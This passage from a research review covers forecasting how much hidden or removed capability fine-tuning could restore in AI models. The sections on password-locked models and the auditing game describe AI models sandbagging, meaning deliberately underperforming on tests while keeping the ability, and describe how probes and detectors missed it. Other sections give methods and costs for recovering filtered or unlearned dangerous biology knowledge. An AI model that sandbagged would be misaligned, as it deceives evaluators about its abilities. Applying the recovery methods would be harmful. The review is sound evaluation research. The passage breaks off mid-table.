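Even the correlation of 0.84 is less useful than it looks, because the gains on the larger cube hardly varied. When Gupta and colleagues divided the models into six groups by probe accuracy, the groups' average gains ranged only from 4.7 to 6.0 points. Adding five points to each model's starting accuracy, without using the probes, would have predicted the final accuracy of all 41 models to within 1.5 points.

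The gains varied much more on the smaller cube, from zero to almost 25 points, but starting accuracy also predicted them well. A model that started at 2.0% gained about 2 points, one at 8.0% gained 18, and one at 12.9% gained 24.8. The probes may have added little to what an ordinary test already showed. No model in these experiments had a poor starting score, a good internal representation and a large gain, the combination that would make probes valuable to an evaluator.

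As the theory section described, a probe can pick up information that a model doesn't use. The researchers found some evidence that these models do use what the probes measure. They replaced a model's representation of the current cube with that of a different cube, and checked whether its next move suited the new cube. It did so more often in models whose training had included predicting the colours.

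The setting was also unusually favourable because the researchers knew that solving a cube requires tracking its squares, and they had varied that ability through pretraining. An evaluator studying whether a model could help with biological weapons would first have to work out which internal variables matter.

### Probes that forecast benchmark scores during pretraining

Developers have a related problem during pretraining, when they want to follow a model's progress without running long tests on every saved checkpoint. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained probes that use a checkpoint's activations on a question to predict how likely the checkpoint is to answer correctly. They report AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher prediction than one it can't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect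 predictions score 1.

On a checkpoint of OLMo3-7B, an open model, linear probes averaged only 0.58 over six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A larger probe, a small neural network that receives activations from every layer, averaged 0.79. Its results ranged from 0.67 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to 0.92 on HumanEval, a programming test, where it was evaluated on only 64 questions. The activations contained the information, but a linear probe could not use most of it. Some of the improvement may also come from the larger probe itself learning which questions are hard.

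A probe trained after 200,000 steps of pretraining still scored 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The probe received the final checkpoint's own activations, so it estimated that checkpoint's demonstrated capability and did not forecast it from the early checkpoint. Once the researchers had trained the probe on the results of ordinary tests, testing a checkpoint took about 3 minutes instead of 47.

The probe was also poor at measuring the size of a change. When the researchers damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, the checkpoint's real average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe predicted a fall from 52% to only 46%. The probe missed about 70% of the decline, although it could still tell easier questions from harder ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the damaged model. A forecast of an elicitation gap could fail in the same way, by identifying the questions a model is most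 likely to learn while badly underestimating how many it will learn.

### Internal signs that come before an ability

A forecast has to use evidence found in the model before the ability appears in its answers. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models that learned tasks such as addition, multiplication and sorting. For all eight tasks and every model size, a linear probe could extract the correct answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. According to the paper, this does not show that the model can use the information. Forecasting from probes would also require knowing how often they succeed on tasks that a model never learns.

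*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looks for a more specific sign. Language models learn to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt, using components called induction heads. These depend on simpler components that carry information from each token to the next. In three families of public models, the simpler components always formed first. In one OLMo model, they were present after 8 billion tokens of training text, and the copying ability passed the paper's threshold by 12 billion. In another, they were present after 1 billion tokens, and the ability passed the threshold by 21 billion. The sign predicted the order of events more reliably than the timing, although developers had saved too few checkpoints to date either event precisely. Researchers could look for this sign only because they already understood how models copy sequences.

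RankMe is a broader measure that does not depend on understanding a particular ability. It estimates how many independent directions a model's representations use. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a paper on language models with fewer than a billion weights, describes versions that were trained with different learning rates but had almost the same MMLU accuracy after pretraining. Further training produced clear differences, and RankMe correlated strongly with the final accuracy, so it helped distinguish models that had similar scores after pretraining.

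However, the result covers only one set of learning rates, and related measures are less dependable across a wider range of models. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied 108 small models and measured the effective rank of the weights that turn their final representations into words. It found that this rank was "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. A general measure of rank also contains no information about the task, so an evaluator could not use it alone to predict whether training would improve a model's biology skills more than its hacking skills.

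### Combining internal features with real training

LENSLLM is a method for choosing language models that combines the neural tangent kernel with results from real fine-tuning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, predict a model's loss after fine-tuning on D examples with the formula

L(D) = B / (F + D^β) + E

F is the error that the kernel predicts will remain after a given amount of training. The method fits B, β and E separately for each model by fine-tuning the model on a subset of the data, then on half of that subset, and so on, and recording the loss each time. LENSLLM's forecast therefore depends partly on trial runs, not only on the frozen model.

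They tested it on 14 models, the largest with 6.7 billion weights, and three collections of text tasks. The correlations with performance after fine-tuning were:

| Basis of the prediction | FLAN | Wikitext | Gigaword |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENSLLM | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| An earlier curve-fitting method without the kernel | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Result of fine-tuning on a subset | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
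| Score before fine-tuning | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.53 |
| Model size | −0.30 | 0.38 | −0.27 |

Scores before fine-tuning were useless or misleading on these tasks, so a better predictor had plenty of room to improve on them. But most of the improvement came from actual training. The earlier method also fits a curve to fine-tuning results, and LENSLLM's correlations were only about 0.02 to 0.03 higher. The kernel improved predictions of the loss itself more, reducing typical errors from roughly 0.1 to 0.03. The whole procedure used between 11% and 23% of the computation needed to fine-tune every model fully.

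Measurements of a model's output can also mislead when the candidates are all the same size. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 models with a billion weights each. Choosing the better model of a pair by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, was right less often than guessing at random, and the best combination of output measures was wrong about 25% of the time.

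*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) trains a classifier to predict which passages of a fine-tuning dataset a model will memorise, using features of the original model, including its response to a single gradient step. The classifier is trained on one earlier fine-tuning run and also works on other subjects, model families and model sizes. If forecasts of ability transferred in the same way, an evaluator could develop them on harmless tasks and apply them to dangerous ones. But memorisation here means reproducing 50 tokens exactly, and a model can reproduce part of a laboratory protocol without being able to adapt the protocol or correct a mistake in it.

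## Experiments with deliberately hidden capabilities

Forecasts of an elicitation gap are hard to check because nobody knows for certain how well a model could do after the best possible fine-tuning. Password-locked models, which perform badly unless the prompt contains a set phrase, avoid this problem because experimenters can measure how much ability is hidden.

### How a password creates a known gap

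Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it did not. Without the password, a locked model therefore scores about as badly as the weak model. The experimenters can measure its actual capability by adding the password.

Suppose a locked model scores 15% without the password and 50% with it. The hidden gap is then 35 points. Later studies report how much of this gap a method recovers:

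recovery = (score after the intervention − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

A method that raises the score to 43% has recovered 28 of the 35 points, or 80%.

The elicitation gap can be larger than the hidden gap, because the password reveals only what the model can do with the right prompt, and fine-tuning may improve it further. With an adequate fine-tuning budget, the elicitation gap is at least as large as the hidden gap, so a forecast that exceeds the hidden gap is not necessarily wrong.

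### Fine-tuning, prompting and steering

In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion weights on coding, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

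The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often stayed far below their unlocked scores, however many examples they trained on. Training on examples from one locked subject also usually restored performance in the others, even when each subject had its own password.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, provided the locked model still gave a reasonable number of good answers. It worked much worse when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B's very poor mathematics, and it failed when the locked model produced random tokens, even though the model still had the full ability in both cases.

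Worked examples and simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) did not raise these models' scores, and only prompts very similar to the password helped.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. It also introduced circuit-broken models, a tougher kind of locked model trained so that both the internal activations and the answers are disrupted when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model.

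In November 2026, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tried several methods on Mistral models of both kinds. Fine-tuning used only four correct examples. The models' accuracy afterwards was:

| Method | Locked, base | Locked, chat | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
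| Starting the model's reply for it | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |

*The Elicitation Game* recommends fine-tuning wherever possible, but fine-tuning with four examples did far worse than prompting on the ordinary locked models. This fits the earlier finding that multiple-choice abilities take hundreds of examples to unlock. An evaluator who fine-tuned on too few examples would have greatly underestimated these models' hidden capabilities.

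### The auditing game

In all these experiments, the researchers knew there was a hidden capability to recover, but an evaluator usually doesn't know whether there is one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore ran a contest between two teams, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means underperforming on a test while keeping the ability it measures.

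A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models sandbagged and three were benign. A blue team of three or four people then had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and train probes. In the second they had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. Their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging were:

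| Model | What it really was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, which probably led them to exaggerate their confidence. They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". They corrected this mistake through fine-tuning, but they ran out of time to train any model on the hacking puzzles and lowered their estimate for Oak, which they had classified correctly in the first phase.

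The blue team had done much better in a 40-hour trial game with simpler models, where they caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. For the final game, the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. They had also given some of the other models odd but harmless habits.

The probes came closest to detecting a hidden ability in a frozen model. The blue team trained them to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to play an honest character from those when it was told to play a dishonest one. On Cedar, the probe scores were clearly raised across many tests, and later analysis showed that they were lower when the model received its password. The signal was real, but the team did not trust it enough to act on it. The probes gave false alarms on Baobab, because of its harmless habits, and on Maple, because the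 ordinary conversations used for comparison were poorly chosen. On Oak, they indicated no more deception when the model was sandbagging than when it was unlocked.

Fine-tuning restored performance much more reliably. For each test, the blue team trained repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. This always raised Cedar above its unlocked score, and the gains on different tests corresponded well to how much it had been underperforming. After the game, the researchers found that the same procedure raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 points.

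But Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points. The other 22 points of the gain were not part of the ability that the red team had hidden. Some may have come from ordinary improvement at the task, and some from luck, because the researchers kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself. The right forecast of the elicitation gap with this budget would be about 35 points. Someone who checked that forecast against the password's effect would wrongly conclude that it was far too high.

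Training sometimes improved benign models too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and a reference model that the blue team knew to be benign gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. These gains were misleading for the blue team, which was looking for sandbagging, but they are real elicitation gaps for an evaluator who wants to know how capable a model could become. At tic-tac-toe, by contrast, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown.

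The gains did not always carry over between tasks. Training Cedar on one science transcript raised its score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests barely raised its hacking score. An evaluator who trained Oak on a harmless task instead of the dangerous one would have missed its hidden ability, which is why Taylor and colleagues favour training on examples from the test itself.

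### Reversing the lock inside the model

Three papers from August and November 2026 recover hidden abilities by changing what happens inside a model as it runs. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded a locked model's activations on the same questions with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, scaled to length one. They then ran the model without the password and replaced its activations h at a few layers with

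h − (h · v)v + t*v

The product h · v measures how far the activations lie along the direction v. The formula replaces that amount with t*, its average value when the model is unlocked. If v pointed along the first activation, with a locked value of −28 and an unlocked value of 68, the edit would turn (−28, 5) into (68, 5).

These are the actual values for one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the value about 61% of the way, to about 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 34% of the gap on average. Le and colleagues argue that earlier steering methods failed because they did not push the activations far enough to reach this threshold.

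On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. It also recovered 99% and 94% on two of the locked Mistral models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a Gemma model. Editing in a random direction recovered almost nothing.

A companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026), explains why the choice of layer matters. Early layers encode whether the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this to determine the answer. Later layers can overwrite an edit made too early, while an edit made too late comes after the model has already computed the wrong answer. Editing a single layer between these points worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%.

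These edits worked poorly on circuit-broken models because training had changed the models' activations at many layers. The edit made one that Le and colleagues built slightly worse, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. On a released circuit-broken model, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. But the model's written answers were mostly incoherent, and the edit recovered only 35% when they counted just the coherent ones. Tan and colleagues did unlock circuit-broken models by replaying the activations that a password produces, but this requires the password, and an evaluator who had it would not need the method.

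Niyigaba and colleagues looked instead at attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. They measured how strongly the heads' outputs varied together across questions and grouped the heads whose outputs tended to vary together. When they told a model to answer wrongly, the outputs within these groups varied together less strongly, in all four models they tested and with all four ways of forming the groups.

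They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. When Mistral-24B was told to underperform on MMLU, this raised its accuracy from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads gave 22%. Switching off the selected heads barely changed the model's accuracy when it was told to answer honestly. In another version, they trained small adjustments to the selected heads on four correct examples, and accuracy reached 71%.

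The methods differ in what an evaluator must have before using them:

| Method | Examples of honest behaviour | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | Activations when playing an honest and a dishonest character | Only for simple true-or-false statements |
| Fine-tuning in the auditing game | None | One solved problem per test |
| Activation edit | Two to five runs in each condition can be enough | None to make the edit |
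| Switching off heads | Runs in an honest condition or a substitute | None for the switch itself, but some to tune the method |
| Adjusting heads | The same | Four, plus those used for tuning |

For an unfamiliar model, honest behaviour may be harder to get than correct answers. The main experiments with activation edits on locked models used the password to get honest behaviour. When Le and colleagues didn't use the password at all, they recovered only about 28% of the gap. For the locked models, Niyigaba and colleagues instead started the model's reply for it and then recorded the heads. This needs no password, but it works because starting the reply already restores part of the ability. It might not help if no prompt did so.

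The examples can come from a harmless task, since a direction found on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking. However, the examples have to involve the same method of hiding. A direction found by instructing a model to underperform recovered almost nothing from a model that had been fine-tuned to underperform.

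### Finding a hidden ability and forecasting its size

A signal can be excellent for detecting whether a model has a hidden ability and still be useless for forecasting an elicitation gap, because the forecast has to estimate the size of the gap in points.

The direction used for the activation edit, for example, also worked as a detector. It separated locked from unlocked runs almost perfectly, even on a different test, but did worse than guessing on a different kind of lock. Because the lock works like a switch, the detector mainly shows whether the lock is on. Two models could produce the same reading even if unlocking raised one's score by 10 points and the other's by 60, since the gain also depends on how good each model is once unlocked.

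Other internal signals were no better at measuring how much capability a model was hiding. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was more active when Cedar was being tested, but it corresponded only weakly to the amount of sandbagging. How much the connections between attention heads weaken isn't a reliable measure either. They weakened less in Qwen3-32B than in gpt-oss-20b under two of the four ways of forming groups, yet the best methods recovered 49 points on MMLU in Qwen and only 16 in gpt-oss.

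An evaluator can use the methods that close the gap to measure it indirectly, by testing the model before and after the intervention and subtracting the scores. For Qwen2.5-32B, the activation edit recovered 94% of a true hidden gap of 98 points, so the estimate would have been about 92 points. That is accurate, but getting it requires changing the model and having a scored test of the dangerous ability. The estimate also covers only what the lock was hiding. On a model like Oak, a perfect edit would reveal the 13 hidden points but miss the further gain from fine-tuning.

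Password-locked models would allow a direct test of whether a model's representations can predict what fine-tuning will unlock. Researchers could build a series of models whose performance with and without the password differs by, say, 10, 30 and 60 points. They could then compute a transferability score for each model without using the password, and check whether models with higher scores improve more after fine-tuning. The studies described here were designed to find or remove a lock, so they don't answer this question.

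### Why real cases may be harder

The main weakness of all this evidence is that the researchers usually hid the ability with a small amount of extra training, which a little more training can easily reverse. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern on small models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models trained from the start to hide the ability needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models trained to hide it afterwards. They did eventually recover it, but a forecast based on the models that learned to hide it later would have underestimated the number of examples needed.

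Interpreting a model's internals may be misleadingly easy for the same reason. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) conclude that how easily researchers can interpret such test models depends strongly on how the models were trained. They were concerned that fine-tuning a finished model to behave in an unusual way might make the behaviour "unrealistically easy" to find. A probe or an activation edit that works on a password-locked model may therefore work partly because the lock is simple.

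Researchers can also make hidden abilities much harder to recover. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that the same brief training recovered 61.4% of the difficult answers from a password-locked model but only 7.8% from a hardened one. A small gain after brief fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden abilities.

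A real model that reasons in writing about whether to underperform might be easier to catch than Cedar, which had learned to underperform without any visible reasoning. But Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might adapt to attempts to draw out its abilities. Every locked model has the hidden ability by design, so success on these models is little evidence of how well forecasting would work for a model that never learned the knowledge or had it removed.

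## Removed or filtered dangerous knowledge

Developers who worry about misuse want a model to lack dangerous knowledge rather than only hide it. They can filter the relevant material out of the pretraining data or train a finished model to lose the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Researchers then fine-tune the model to measure how much of the knowledge comes back, and a few studies have also examined the frozen representations of the same models.

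### A genome model trained without certain viruses

Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. As a safety measure, its developers left the genomes of many viruses, including those that infect humans, out of the training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests they call BioRiskEval to check how well this worked on the version with 7 billion weights.

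In one test, they predicted how mutations affect viral proteins and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. The score is the average Spearman correlation between the two, ignoring its sign. They made the predictions both from the model's own outputs, using the probability it gave each mutated sequence, and from a linear probe on its frozen activations:

| Source of the predictions | Correlation with measurements |
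|---|---|
| Evo 2's outputs before fine-tuning | 0.034 |
| Evo 2's outputs after fine-tuning | 0.164 |
| Probe on Evo 2 before fine-tuning | 0.159 |
| Probe on a chat model, as a control | about 0.104 |

The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. It raised the output score by 0.130, which is the elicitation gap for that budget. Subtracting the starting score from the probe's score would have given a forecast of 0.125. The probe's score hardly changed during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the representation already contained the knowledge and that fine-tuning brought it out.

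The match is weak evidence that probes can predict elicitation gaps. It covers a single model, so we can't tell whether a model with a lower probe score would have gained less. It also depends on when the researchers stopped training. The output score rose steadily during fine-tuning, so the same forecast would have been too high for a shorter run and might have been too low for a longer one.

A more serious problem is that the control scored about two-thirds as high as Evo 2. The control was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's probe score of 0.159 was 52.8% higher than the control's, which was therefore about 0.104 (0.159 / 1.528). As with the untrained digit network described earlier, much of the score came from training the probe, here on 5,600 labelled mutations. Only about 0.055 of Evo 2's score reflects what it in particular had learned.

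The comparison with fine-tuning is also uneven because the probe was trained on laboratory measurements, while the fine-tuning used only sequences. Someone who had the measurements could fine-tune on them too, and might well do better than either method in the table. The probe's test set also differed slightly, leaving out two of the 16 datasets and the mutations used for training. This matters less because the output scores started low and rose in the same way on the probe's test set.

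A forecaster could have roughly predicted the result of fine-tuning Evo 2 without looking inside the model, by guessing that it would catch up with an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning brought it near the level of ESM-2, a protein model trained without Evo 2's filter. Even that level is low, and Wei and colleagues say that Evo 2's current abilities are not readily exploitable.

In another test, on predicting how virulent a virus is, perplexity was a poor guide to what the model's representation contained. Perplexity here measures how badly the model predicts the sequences themselves. Fine-tuning reduced it sharply within 100 steps but improved the best probe's correlation with measured virulence by only about 5%. Before fine-tuning, that correlation was already 0.46, 77% above the control. A developer who relied on the filtered model's high perplexity would have underestimated how well virulence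 could be predicted from its representation. The test had no output score for virulence, so it provides no elicitation gap to forecast.

### Filtering and model size

In their October 2026 study, Maiwald and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered versions of protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. This let them measure what the filter had removed as well as what fine-tuning restored.

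Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in the larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects on these proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without the filter.

Larger models also cost more to restore. They improved faster per fine-tuning step but had more to regain. The table gives the cost of matching an unfiltered model of the same size, converted to US dollars at the study's rate. It also gives the filter's effect on the frozen-model probe described at the start, which predicts what parts of a protein touch.

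| Model size | Probe's loss from filtering | Cost to restore sequence prediction | Cost to restore mutation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.6 points | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 1.7 points | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | 2.8 points | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The probe's loss and the cost of recovery rise together, but both also rise with model size. An evaluator could get the same order from size alone, and three sizes are too few to show whether the probe adds anything. (The probe results also come from a slightly narrower filter than the costs.)

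The costs exclude finding and preparing suitable data, and the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. The cost is not a real obstacle at these sizes, but they suggest it could become one for much larger models.

Fine-tuning restored part of the lost ability without the removed material. The researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements that the filter had allowed, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed 0.091 ahead. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a forecast should cover fine-tuning by people who have the removed data, people who have only permitted data, or both.

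### Gaps measured by training language models

Filtering has held up better in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some with text on sensitive biology topics and some without it. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within a few hundred steps.

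Overcoming a model's resistance to fine-tuning can be cheap even when it takes many steps. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about 50 dollars for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to use it. The main obstacles would therefore be data and skill.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a test could exaggerate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their multiple-choice biology test, where random guessing scores 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Attacks on the model's activations raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the version with separate ratings. The researchers suspect this was because the models had picked up test-taking tricks. A probe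 trained on multiple-choice labels could learn the same tricks, and might then predict a gain in test score that has little to do with biology.

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, also published in August 2025, started from a model that had learned some of the relevant material. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. To check the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. With refusals trained away in both, the two did about equally well on biology, so the halving had no visible effect.

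Even after fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored below o3, a stronger OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. Wallace and colleagues did not train it on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its scores further. Their result therefore mostly concerns elicitation, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their models the missing material. Both teams measured the gap by training, without computing a transferability score to check against it.

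### Identical outputs, different speed of recovery

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, disputed the *Deep Ignorance* result. They rescaled some of the weights in the released models in such a way that the changes cancelled out. Each model's outputs stayed the same, but fine-tuning now changed it at a different speed. The effect is the same as in the two tiny networks in the theory section. After 293 updates, the models' average accuracy was:

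| Model | On the training questions | On new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once rescaling is taken into account, but their figures support a weaker claim. The sped-up filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on the training questions but stayed six points behind on new questions, which test knowledge better. They also sped up only the filtered model. Each figure averages only three runs, which often differed by several points, and the runs were far shorter than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

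The result matters for forecasting whichever side is right about filtering. The rescaling does not change the activations that each layer passes on, so the usual probes and transferability scores would be the same before and after it. Yet the two versions of the unfiltered model ended 17.3 points apart on new questions. Any forecast based only on those activations would be wrong by at least 8.6 points for one of them. An evaluator could reduce this problem by also measuring gradients.

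Rosati and colleagues also proved that a representation can contain no information about a label and regain it after one training step. Suppose an input x is either −1 or 1, the label equals x, and the last layer computes wx with w = 0. The output is always 0, so it contains no usable information about the label, and no probe can read the label from it. If training minimises half the squared error with a learning rate of 1, a single update changes w to 1, and the layer then always outputs the correct label.

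The example works only if x still contains the information, so a forecaster who also probed earlier layers would find it. Finding nothing at one layer is therefore not enough, but the proof does not rule out forecasts that use the whole network.

Conversely, information can stay readable in a model while the behaviour that relied on it becomes slower to restore. In another of their examples, a single weight learns a label of −1 or 1, and later training shrinks it towards zero. Its sign still reveals the label perfectly, but the smaller the weight becomes, the more updates it takes to restore the original behaviour. They saw a similar pattern in a small language model, which tended to recover faster when the relevant material came later in its training.

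### How much returns after unlearning

Unlearning usually gives much weaker protection than filtering. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which originally scored 70% on a multiple-choice test. They then tried to bring the knowledge back by changing the models' weights or activations. The table shows the best version from each method:

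| Unlearning method | Score after unlearning | Score after the strongest attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 42 points |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 31 points |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 32 points |
| Representation noising | 29% | 65% | 36 points |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 47 points |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 40 points |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 8 points |
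| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 33 points |

The scores after unlearning are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, and they are of little use for predicting the gains. ELM and TAR started only four points apart, but one gained 47 points and the other 8. A good internal measure would be most useful in this situation.

A useful forecast should also beat the simple prediction that fine-tuning restores all the removed knowledge. Predicting a return to 70% would have been right to within 13 points for seven of the eight methods, and to within 6 points for six of them. It would have been badly wrong only for TAR. General damage doesn't explain this exception, because the TAR and gradient-difference models had both lost most of their ability to hold a conversation, yet the gradient-difference model recovered almost completely.

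Che and colleagues found that three factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked. Fine-tuning on relevant material differed from the other attacks, including those that alter activations. An evaluator should therefore be careful about substituting an activation attack for fine-tuning.

A small measured gain from fine-tuning can also reflect poorly chosen training settings. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some unlearning methods delayed relearning at low learning rates, but none of those tested prevented it once the researchers tried a wide enough range of learning rates. A forecast calibrated on badly tuned runs will underestimate how much fine-tuning could recover.

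### Do probes predict what retraining recovers?

Unlearning often leaves a model's representations largely intact. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) compared models before unlearning, after it and after relearning. When a model had unlearned one set of material and the loss was reversible, the similarity between its representations and the original model's stayed close to the maximum of 1 at almost every layer. This is consistent with using intact representations as a sign of recoverable knowledge, but a forecast needs a measure that distinguishes models that recover a lot from those that recover little.

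A probe may also miss knowledge that is still in the model. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to generate whole answers from the activations at each layer, and recovered a good deal of material that the unlearned models no longer produced. The unlearning method RMU had looked successful on multiple-choice questions and in earlier tests with linear probes, but these stronger probes recovered more from RMU models than from models unlearned with some methods that had looked less successful on multiple-choice questions.

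The researchers then trained models to defeat such probes, using a method they call PARS, and tested whether this reduced relearning. It did on a set of news articles. After brief retraining, models trained with PARS scored 26.8 on reproducing the articles, compared with 39.5 to 78.9 for five other methods. (The paper's text describes the advantage over one rival as 61%, but its table gives about 35%.) On questions about invented authors, PARS and an older method called NPO both ended at 20.4, but PARS had started lower, so its score rose 7.4 points while NPO's rose 1.8. Less readable representations therefore went with less relearning on the news articles but not on the author questions.

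The most direct test of prediction comes from Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*. They examined 398 public models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. Their score, J-Access, measures how often a forgotten answer is still close to the surface inside a model that does not give it. The method takes an activation h from the middle or later layers and computes

token scores = W · norm(Jh)

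J is a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activation on average. The function norm rescales the result, and W converts it into a score for every token. If a token from the forgotten answer is among the top ten, the answer counts as accessible. The researchers then place the model on a scale between one that never saw the facts and the original that knew them:

J-Access = (A − A_never) / (A_original − A_never)

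Here A is the share of questions with an accessible answer. If A is 48% for the unlearned model, 20% for a model trained without the facts and 60% for the original, J-Access is (48 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.7. The median across the 398 models was 0.69, so a typical model's A had moved less than a third of the way from the original's value to that of a model trained without the facts.

Song and colleagues fine-tuned a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. They gave the same training to the model that had never seen the facts and subtracted its result, so that new learning would not count as recovery. The Spearman correlations with J-Access were:

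| Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|
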